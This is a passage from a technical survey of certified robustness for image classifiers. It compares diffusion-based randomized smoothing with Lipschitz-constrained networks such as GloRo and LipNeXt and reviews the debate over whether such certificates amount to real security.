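| Best earlier method at each radius | varies | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The 71.1% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the improvement at a radius of 0.5 is clear. Carlini and colleagues claimed to beat every earlier certified defence up to a radius of 2, but their comparison includes an earlier ensemble method that did slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0, though within the margin of error. At a radius of 3.0, the ensemble method was ahead by ten points. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the denoiser invents content when the noise is very strong.

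The whole system has 857 million parameters, which meets the "hundreds of millions" that DeepMind's researchers had in mind in 2019. At the lowest noise level, it loses less than six points of clean accuracy. But the radius is still only 0.5.

### How much came from better models

Carlini and colleagues used the theorem and voting procedure of Cohen and colleagues unchanged, so none of the gain came from better certification. Kyungmin Lee had already combined smoothing with a diffusion model in 2021, and certified 41% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues thought Lee's results were weaker because the diffusion models available then were not good enough.

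BEiT and the vision transformer (ViT) that Carlini and colleagues used to classify CIFAR-10 had both been trained on more images than the standard training set contains. On CIFAR-10, the researchers separated the effect of this extra data from that of the denoiser. They also tried fine-tuning, a short period of further training, on denoised images.

| System on CIFAR-10 | Extra training pictures | Certified, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
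|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser from 2020 | no | 41.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion model, Wide-ResNet classifier | no | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned | no | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| Diffusion model, ViT classifier | yes | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned | yes | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| SmoothAdv | yes | 63.4% | 39.6% |

At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion model brought the largest improvement, although the classifier also changed between the first two rows. Extra images added about seven points without fine-tuning but less than two with it. The best new system scored only two points higher than SmoothAdv, which trains the classifier to withstand attacks on the vote, at a radius of 0.5, and four points lower at 1.0.

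Part of the diffusion model's advantage comes from training on many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only on noise at σ = 0.5, the ViT correctly classified 60.1% of the denoised images at that level. Training on three levels raised this to 68.1%, and training on the full range used for ordinary diffusion models raised it to 72.3%.

The 14-point improvement on ImageNet has no equally clean breakdown. The earlier systems mostly used much smaller classifiers and no extra training images, so the improvement reflects a better denoiser, a better classifier and more data together.

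### Repeated denoising and voting

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) went back to denoising in many steps, but repeated the whole process several times with different random numbers and took a majority vote. This vote decides the label of one noisy copy, and the usual smoothing vote then counts the labels of all the copies.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule. An ideal diffusion model that starts from a noisy picture a will produce a clean picture x with a probability density proportional to

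p(x)·exp(−‖x − a‖²/(2σ²)),

where p(x) is how common such pictures are. The results are therefore likely to be realistic pictures close to a. Several different pictures of a panda may lie nearby, and recovering any of them gives the right label. Xiao and colleagues showed that the region where an idealised denoiser leads to the right label is a union of convex regions around such pictures, and may be much larger than the region around the original alone. Real diffusion models only approximate this ideal, so the actual certificates still come from the ordinary smoothing vote.

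An inner vote can greatly increase the radius. Suppose each denoising attempt gives the label "panda" with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority of five attempts is then "panda" with probability 0.94, which raises the radius from 0.84σ to 1.57σ. The gain is smaller if the errors come from the original noise, which all five attempts share. If "panda" has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong label has the remaining 0.6, voting makes the wrong label even more likely.

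Xiao and colleagues reported an average improvement of 7% on ImageNet. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) later tested the method in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* and found a benefit only at high noise levels. They proposed their own method, which gives the denoiser repeated access to the original picture.

Their method starts from pure noise. At each step, it mixes the diffusion model's current guess with the picture and then adds noise, so the picture guides the result. Each use of the picture gives an attacker's changes another chance to influence the label. Shpilevskiy and colleagues therefore used differential privacy to limit the total of 1/σ² across all uses to its value for a single use in ordinary smoothing. For instance, two uses with noise of σ = 1.41 count as much as one with σ = 1. Once the total reaches the limit, the method finishes without the picture, and the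 usual radius formula applies.

The comparison used 250 ImageNet pictures, with 10,000 noisy samples of each. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of zero, which is the share of pictures the classifier labels correctly without abstaining.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, one attempt | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
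| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive denoising, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

At σ = 1.0, the simplest method was still the best. At the higher noise levels, adaptive denoising beat DensePure with five votes by three and two images out of 250, differences that could easily be chance. Its lead of 21 images over one-step denoising at σ = 1.5 is more convincing, but in the versions without voting, such leads narrowed at larger radii.

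### Training on denoised pictures

One-step denoising leaves errors in the picture. If the denoiser estimates the noise as ẑ instead of z, its output is

x + σ·(z − ẑ),

so the same mistake does more damage when σ is larger. An ordinary classifier has never seen pictures with such errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the hardest cases. They drew random noise, changed it in the direction that most increased the classifier's error after denoising, and used the resulting picture for fine-tuning.

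They tested this on ImageNet with the same diffusion model and a smaller classifier of 87 million parameters:

| Classifier | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on randomly noised, then denoised pictures | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on the hardest cases | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

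These percentages come from only 100 pictures, so the 74% has a margin of error of almost nine points and does not clearly beat the 71.1% from 2022. The improvement from either kind of fine-tuning is more credible because it appears at every radius and agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, but at a radius of 2.0, fine-tuning on the hardest cases beat fine-tuning on random ones by only one picture.

Another weakness is that all these systems use one noise level, σ, for every picture, although some pictures can tolerate much more noise than others. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) proved that certificates remain valid when σ varies from picture to picture, as long as it stays constant within the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the label, and certify both choices. The picture's certified radius is the smaller of the two, for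 example 0.8 if the choice of σ is stable to 0.8 and the label to 1.2.

Sun and colleagues report gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation per prediction. They describe their CIFAR-10 gains as relative. If the ImageNet gains are relative too, a gain of 8.6% on an accuracy of 60% would be about five percentage points.

### The cost of one certificate

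Each noisy copy has to pass through both the denoiser and the classifier. For the system that Carlini and colleagues built, one certificate takes

10,000 × (552 million + 305 million) ≈ 8.6 trillion

parameter uses, if each pass uses every parameter once. An ordinary BEiT prediction takes 305 million, about 28,000 times fewer. The true amount of arithmetic is larger, because the networks apply many parameters repeatedly across the picture.

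Carlini and colleagues report a running time of 1.5 seconds "per image" on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, with images processed in batches of 32. A certificate takes about eight minutes if this is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy. The first reading is more plausible, because certifying their 1,000 pictures at three noise levels would then take about 390 processor-hours instead of about 12,500.

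Certifying all 50,000 test pictures at eight minutes each would take about 6,500 processor-hours. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 processor-hours for Cohen and colleagues' much smaller network, using ten times as many noisy copies of each picture. Repeated denoising and inner votes multiply the processing time further.

Using fewer copies saves time but reduces the radius. The next table assumes σ = 0.5, an error rate of 0.1% and 1.5 seconds per batch of 32.

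| Noisy copies | Time per picture | Radius if 99% of votes agree | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 47 seconds | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 8 minutes | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 78 minutes | 1.14 | 1.91 |

For a picture with 99% agreement, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 makes certification a hundred times faster and shrinks the radius by about 14%. The loss is much greater near the maximum certifiable radius. To certify a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0, a picture can have at most three dissenting votes among 10,000 (0.03%), compared with about 100 among 100,000 (0.1%). The smaller sample may therefore partly explain why Carlini and colleagues certified only 13.1% of pictures at that radius, since Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000 copies.

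*RRISE* proposes reducing the amount of sampling by using a surrogate model to estimate the radius. The estimate is a certificate only if it comes with a guaranteed limit on how far it can exceed the true radius.

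## Networks with built-in limits on change, 2021 to 2026

A Lipschitz network is built with a limit on how fast its scores can change, so a single ordinary prediction also provides a certificate. Smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies to certify one picture. Between 2021 and 2026, Lipschitz networks grew from small ones on small pictures to one with two billion parameters on ImageNet. Their certified accuracy kept rising while progress with interval methods stalled, which makes them the best evidence so far that certification without sampling can scale. On ImageNet, however, they are still far less accurate than smoothed classifiers.

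### From a lead to a radius

A function has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose the top class leads a rival by m points, and this lead has a Lipschitz constant K. A change of ℓ2 length r can reduce the lead by at most K·r, so the rival cannot overtake the top class within a radius of

R = m/K.

If "panda" leads "gibbon" by 2 points and K is 4, the radius R for that pair is 0.5. The picture's certified radius is the smallest R over all rival classes.

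Many developers limit how fast the whole list of scores can change, instead of limiting each lead separately. If the list moves by a Euclidean distance of 1, the score for "panda" can fall by 0.71 while the score for "gibbon" rises by 0.71, so panda's lead can shrink by √2, or about 1.41. If the list has Lipschitz constant L, a lead of m therefore gives a certified radius of m/(√2·L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has some Lipschitz constant, except networks that use attention. But nobody knows its value for an ordinary network, and the easy estimate is far too high. A better estimate alone would not be enough, because ordinary training does nothing to push the boundaries between classes away from the pictures. Developers need both a known constant and a training method that produces large leads.

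### Why the easy estimate is too high

An easy way to estimate a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any change in its input. The product is a valid upper limit, but it can be too high because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

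Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together the two layers return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. A certificate based on the product would cover only a hundredth of the radius that the true constant allows.

The error compounds with depth. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) calculated a product of around ten million for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. The fastest rates of change they could find near the test pictures averaged about 96. With a product of ten million, even a lead of 10 points certifies a radius of only one millionth.

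Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so they preserve the length of every change, and a stack of them has a constant of exactly 1 at any depth. A ReLU between the layers also has a constant of 1, but it erases changes to negative values, which makes the product of the constants a loose bound again. Most Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs. It turns both (3, −1) and (−1, 3) into (3, −1), so it may swap the two values but never discards either.

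### GloRo: training a network against its own limit

Leino and colleagues kept ordinary layers and trained the network to make the product small. Their system, GloRo, adds an artificial class that means "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of the artificial class is

max over rivals i of [fᵢ(x) + ε·Kⱼᵢ],

where fᵢ(x) is the score of class i and Kⱼᵢ limits how fast the lead of j over i can change. Suppose "panda" scores 5, "gibbon" scores 4 and ε is 36/255, or about 0.14. With K = 4, the artificial class scores 4.56 and "panda" wins, so the label is certified. With K = 10, the artificial class wins with 5.41 and the network abstains. Training counts every abstention as a mistake, which rewards both small constants and large leads.

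On CIFAR-10, this reduced the product from around ten million to 15.8. The fastest change Leino and colleagues could find anywhere was 11.0, or 70% of that limit. The share was 83% on handwritten digits but only 47% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 58.4%, seven points higher than the best earlier method without sampling in their comparison, and clean accuracy was 77.0%. Attacks failed on 69.2% of the pictures, so up to 11 points of real robustness could have gone uncertified because the limit was loose. The researchers estimated that a limit of 11.0 would have raised certified accuracy to 64%.

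Leino and colleagues proved that if a separate local constant for each picture can certify a finite set of pictures, some classifier can certify the same pictures with a single constant for all possible inputs. Other researchers had doubted that a single constant could ever be precise enough, and had used local ones. The classifier in the proof uses the distance to the nearest boundary between classes as its score, which changes at the same rate everywhere. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it. But GloRo beat a method that relied on local constants, which suggests that the single constant was not the main obstacle.

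### Building orthogonal layers

Other groups built the limit into each layer. The weights must stay orthogonal throughout training, although an ordinary training step would destroy that property. One solution is to train an unrestricted table of numbers and convert it into an orthogonal one with a formula such as the Cayley transform,

W = (I − V)(I + V)⁻¹.

Here I is the table that leaves every input unchanged, and V is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. For two inputs, V contains a single free number, a. Every value of a makes W a rotation (a = 1 gives a quarter turn), so training can adjust a freely. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that the formula cannot produce orthogonal tables that exactly reverse some direction, such as a half turn.

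Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture, and making the grid orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. In 2021, Trockman and Kolter solved this by using the Fourier transform to turn a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, then applying the Cayley transform to each matrix. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 36/255, and that two later kinds of orthogonal convolution certified 62.6% and 64.3%.

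### The first fast deterministic certificates on ImageNet

Deeper networks of this kind did not get better. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, identified one cause in the residual block, which adds the output of a few layers to their own input:

r(x) = x + g(x).

If g has a constant K, the usual limit for the block x + g(x) is 1 + K. The block reaches that limit only if the changes in x and g(x) point in the same direction, and two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With K = 1, perpendicular changes of length 1 add up to a length of 1.41 instead of 2. Over ten blocks, the total factor would be 32 instead of 1,024.

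Hu and colleagues replaced g with a single convolution and moved the switching elements outside the block. The block then computes only weighted sums, so its constant can be calculated directly. They called the design LiResNet.

They also changed the loss to push down the scores of all competing classes at once. GloRo's loss pushes down only the strongest competitor, which keeps changing when there are many classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the strongest competitor changed from one pass through the training data to the next for more than 30% of pictures early in training, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

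LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet pictures at 36/255, and Hu and colleagues believed these were the first fast deterministic certificates on the dataset.

BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, raised this to 37.6% in 2025. Its layers use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V can be almost any tall table of numbers and Vᵀ is V with rows and columns exchanged. W reverses the part of the input that lies along the columns of V and leaves the rest alone, like a mirror.

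BRONet beat LiResNet by 2.3 points in the paper's tests. The new layer accounted for only 0.5 of those points, and a change in how the network combines values from neighbouring positions added another 0.5. The other 1.3 came from a new loss, based on the argument that a network with a low Lipschitz constant can represent fewer functions and so cannot give the correct class a large lead on every picture. The loss therefore puts less weight on pictures where that lead is already large. Adding two million computer-generated pictures to the training data helped more than all three changes, raising certified accuracy to 40.7%.

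### LipNeXt: small rotations and shifts

Formulas that convert free tables into orthogonal ones take a lot of computation in large networks. *LipNeXt* (January 2026) instead starts with an orthogonal table X and multiplies it by a small rotation at each training step:

X ← X·exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

A is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient, so exp(A) is always orthogonal. Since large networks train with small steps, A is small, and the first three to five terms of the power series for exp(A) are usually enough.

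For two inputs, exp(A) is a rotation by an angle θ. With θ = 0.03, stopping the series after A²/2 lengthens a vector by about one part in ten million, so 10,000 such steps would lengthen it by 0.1%. Stopping after A, which amounts to an ordinary training step, would make the vector about 90 times too long over the same 10,000 steps. LipNeXt removes the remaining error by replacing each table with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

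LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Its developers proved that a convolution on a single channel, with opposite edges of the picture joined, preserves the length of every change only if its grid contains exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. A blur that averages neighbouring pixels, for example, does not preserve length, because it turns a pattern of alternating +1 and −1 into zeros.

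Each LipNeXt block therefore works as follows:

1. Add a learned code that marks each position in the picture.
2. Mix the channels, the values stored at each position, with an orthogonal table R.
3. Shift one-sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the other three-quarters in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal table M.
5. Take the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

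Only the shifts move information between positions. Without them, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

Transformers use attention, in which each position's output is a weighted average over all positions. The weights depend on products of the inputs, so the output can change faster as the inputs grow. In the simplest case, two positions hold the numbers x and t, and the weights for the first output are proportional to exp(x·x) and exp(x·t). At x = 0, that output changes at a rate of 1/2 + t²/4 as x changes, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100, so no single constant bounds the rate for all inputs. A limit exists if the inputs stay within a fixed range, but it can be very large. Hu and colleagues tried several replacements for attention that do have a Lipschitz constant, and none could compete with LiResNet.

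### ImageNet results

The next table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* used separately trained networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet with generated pictures | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
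| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, the larger LipNeXt network's certified accuracy was eight points higher than LiResNet's, and its clean accuracy was more than twice as high. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points without generated training images but by only 0.5 points with them, although it has 23 times as many parameters. Nobody has yet reported ImageNet results for LipNeXt trained with generated images.

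Much of LipNeXt's advantage comes from its size. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters reached 71.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 70.6% for a BRONet of about the same size.

The clean accuracy of these networks remains low by ImageNet standards. Among ordinary classifiers, Inception-v3 reaches 77.5%, and BEiT reaches 88.6% with about a seventh as many parameters as the larger LipNeXt.

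### Do the gains saturate?

In theory, larger Lipschitz networks should perform better. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it with an erratic one, where d is the number of dimensions of the data. If so, earlier Lipschitz networks were too small.

*LipNeXt* claims that its gains do not level off as the network grows. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1. The networks in the rows below all have 32 blocks, but each has wider layers than the one before, and so about twice as many parameters.

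| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| about 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. In total, a 16-fold increase added 7.1 points.

Adding more blocks worked less well. At a fixed width, going from 32 to 128 blocks quadrupled the parameters but raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%, and the last doubling lowered it slightly. This plateau is uncertain because *LipNeXt* reports both 26.8% and 28.9% for a network with 128 blocks of that width, in separate comparisons, without explaining the difference. If training runs do vary by two points, that variation is as large as the gain from a doubling.

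On the full dataset, the only doubling was from one to two billion parameters. It added 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1, less than any doubling of width added on the 400 classes. The gains had not stopped, but they were small for such an increase in size. At 1.3 points per doubling, reaching 50% at a radius of 1 would take about 21 more doublings, which would make the network about two million times larger.

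More training data could make larger networks more useful. On CIFAR-10, scaling up LipNeXt eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the training set was too small. With generated images added to the training set, a network of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The high clean accuracy suggests that limiting the Lipschitz constant does not make low accuracy on ImageNet unavoidable, though CIFAR-10 is a much easier task.

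### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates compared

Leino and colleagues compared GloRo with ordinary randomized smoothing on small pictures, at the same ℓ2 radii:

| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, GloRo | Certified accuracy, smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 58.4% | 64.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 22.4% | 16.9% |

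GloRo and smoothing each did better in two comparisons, but GloRo was about 90,000 times as fast. It certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours.

On ImageNet, smoothing is much more accurate than these networks. The next table compares the larger LipNeXt with the 2022 diffusion-based system of Carlini and colleagues at a radius of 1.

| | LipNeXt | Smoothing with a diffusion model |
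|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| Clean accuracy | 41.0% | 77.1% |
| Noisy copies per certificate | none | 10,000 |
| Parameter uses per certificate | 2 billion | 8.6 trillion |
| Chance of certifying a non-robust picture | none, if the constant is right | at most 0.1% |

Extra training images helped Carlini and colleagues but do not explain the whole gap, since Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% at this radius without any. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, and that guarantee also holds at every smaller radius, so smoothing leads by at least about 30 points at 36/255.

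Lipschitz networks therefore suit systems that need a certificate with every prediction in real time, but they require special layers and training from scratch. Smoothing can use an existing network, but the system must be able to wait minutes for each certificate and tolerate a small chance of error.

The deterministic guarantee depends on the accuracy of the calculated constant. GloRo and LiResNet estimate each layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early makes the certified radius too large. Some orthogonal convolutions are only approximately orthogonal. Lai and colleagues found that one popular design lost its orthogonality for some starting weights, even in high-precision arithmetic.

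Small errors of this kind compound. A LipNeXt network with 32 blocks applies 96 orthogonal matrices in sequence. If each one enlarged a change in its input by 0.1%, the network's true Lipschitz constant could be about 10% higher than assumed, and the certified radii would be about 10% too large. Repeatedly restoring orthogonality should keep the actual error far smaller, and developers can also measure the finished matrices and correct the constant.

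The certificates also cover little beyond small ℓ2 changes. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying the layer constants gives a loose bound for the ℓ∞ norm, where other methods work better.

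## Whether a certificate means security: the debate from 2018 to 2025

A certificate covers only changes to an input that are smaller than a chosen limit, even when certified accuracy is high. From 2018, critics argued that real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit. Others later showed that rounding errors and bugs had made some certificates false. Defenders replied that a secure classifier should at least resist small changes.

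### Attackers who can make large changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice. The five researchers included Goodfellow, who had helped to create the altered panda. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and found realistic examples of every kind except those limited to unnoticeable changes, the kind that most defences assumed.

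| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A changed input that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| A changed input with the same content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter, and viewers put up with cropping |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A banned visitor wears a disguise that fools both face recognition and the guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | A spammer's advertisement, or malware that still has to work |
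| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Papers on defences often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that such an alteration takes effort and expertise and may not work on a real car, whereas anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs in any case, because the wind blows some down.

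They also tested the best defence then available for MNIST's handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network that nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When they ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving each digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, typically within six tries. The network had no certificates, but certificates at a radius of 0.3 would not have ruled out either attack.

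Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended small norm-limited changes to inputs as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other attacks. By 2018 this had not happened, because the best defences trained networks directly against changes within the chosen limit and gave little protection against anything else.

### The cost when nobody alters the input

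An attacker may not need to alter a picture at all. Gilmer and colleagues described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Any defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, as certified training does, makes this attack easier.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that developers should choose a model by estimating how often attackers will be present.

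The results in earlier sections allow a rough version of that estimate. Suppose that attackers alter a share p of all inputs, always within the limit, and that an ordinary network gets every altered input wrong. If the ordinary network has clean accuracy c₀, and the certified one has clean accuracy c and certified accuracy v, the certified network is sure to make fewer mistakes overall when

p > (c₀ − c)/(c₀ − c + v).

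| Certified system | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, certified system | Certified accuracy | Share of inputs attacked at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% | 16% |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 51% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | 88.6% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 8% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 88.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 43% |

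At 8/255, attackers would have to alter about half of all inputs before the certified network was the better choice. The calculation counts every mistake equally, so it understates the value of certificates where an error caused by an attacker does far more harm than an accidental one. It overstates their value if attackers change inputs by more than the limit, because the certified accuracy is then no longer guaranteed.

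### When the true label changes inside the ball

A larger radius would cover more attacks, but the ball may then include pictures that a person would label differently. A certified network gives these the same label as the rest of the ball, so an attacker can change what the picture shows without changing the network's label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) called such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

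Researchers had certified the largest ℓ∞ radii on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.4 lets an attacker dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which leaves little contrast. At 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar training digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

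At a limit of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that had a certified accuracy of 87% at the same limit. The network came from Zhang and colleagues, who developed CROWN-IBP.

| Altered digits, ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 | Network agrees with the original label | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 96% | 63% |
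| 50 made by hand | not reported | 12% |

The certificates were mathematically correct. The 87% figure was for agreement with the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the altered digits. Robust training made this weakness worse. On the program's successful examples, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five robustly trained networks did so between 8% and 27% of the time.

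A better measure of distance than a norm would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Anyone with a perfect measure could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

On photographs, the radii that researchers can certify are mostly still too small to include images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 change of 19, while the certificates in earlier sections reach about 3. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, reliably fooled people. So even if certified training improved greatly, developers could not keep raising the radius without certifying wrong labels.

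### The case for small guarantees

Mangal, Leino and colleagues gave the fullest defence of the field in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). Several of them had developed Lipschitz networks such as GloRo and LiResNet, and they recommended this approach over others. They conceded that "certified defenses are not widely adopted" and that the practical impact of the research was unclear.

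Defenders of certification mainly argue that resistance to small input changes is a minimal requirement. If a change too small to see switches a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", the network must be relying on something that has nothing to do with pandas. Failing this test is a good reason not to trust a classifier where security matters, although passing it does not make the classifier safe.

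They also argued that methods for norm balls can extend to other changes. A single number, the angle, describes each rotated version of a picture, so a verifier can limit the angle even though the rotated versions do not form a norm ball of pixel values. But no formula captures everything that "looks the same" to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

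Gilmer and colleagues' stop sign example shows the weak point of the minimal-requirement argument. Attackers look for the easiest method, so ruling out small changes improves security only if the other methods are harder. Mangal and colleagues' own list of physical attacks includes patterned glasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and stickers that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A certificate for a small ball usually would not cover such conspicuous changes to part of a scene.

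Mangal and colleagues have a stronger argument about the cycle of attack and defence. They proved that accuracy under any attack within the radius ε cannot fall below certified accuracy, apart from sampling error in a finite test set. The proof assumes that ordinary pictures from different classes are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label never changes within ε of an ordinary picture.

The experiment with handwritten digits violated the second assumption. Mangal and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable because pictures of different classes in standard datasets are well separated. But a dataset can be well separated just because it lacks the pictures in between. MNIST's digits are all centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that even an infinitely large MNIST might not include their altered digits. The assumption is much more plausible for photographs at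 a radius of 2/255, so the theorem is most useful when certificates cover only very small changes.

Mangal and colleagues also argued that robustness need not reduce accuracy when the classes are far enough apart. They rely on a proof that, like the one for GloRo, shows only that a suitable classifier exists. The break-even table shows how far short of it the networks trained to date fall.

### Certificates for manipulated pictures

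A deployed system could try to certify each picture it receives and refuse any that fail. Mangal and colleagues proved that such a system accepts no adversarial examples, provided the attacker changes the original picture by at most ε. The original then lies within ε of the received picture, so a certificate of radius ε around the received picture also covers the original, and both get the same label.

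Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, objected that this proviso is easy to overlook. A certificate gives a distance within which no change to a picture will alter its predicted class, but a picture that has already been manipulated can have a certificate too.

Suppose that pictures lie along a line, with "panda" below 2 and "gibbon" above it. An attacker moves a panda from 0 to 3. The result is one unit past the boundary, so a system that requires a radius of 0.5 accepts it as a gibbon with a valid certificate. The certificate correctly rules out an original panda between 2.5 and 3.5, but this doesn't help the victim, because the original was at 0. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had already demonstrated this kind of attack, using large changes to produce mislabelled pictures with "spoofed" certificates.

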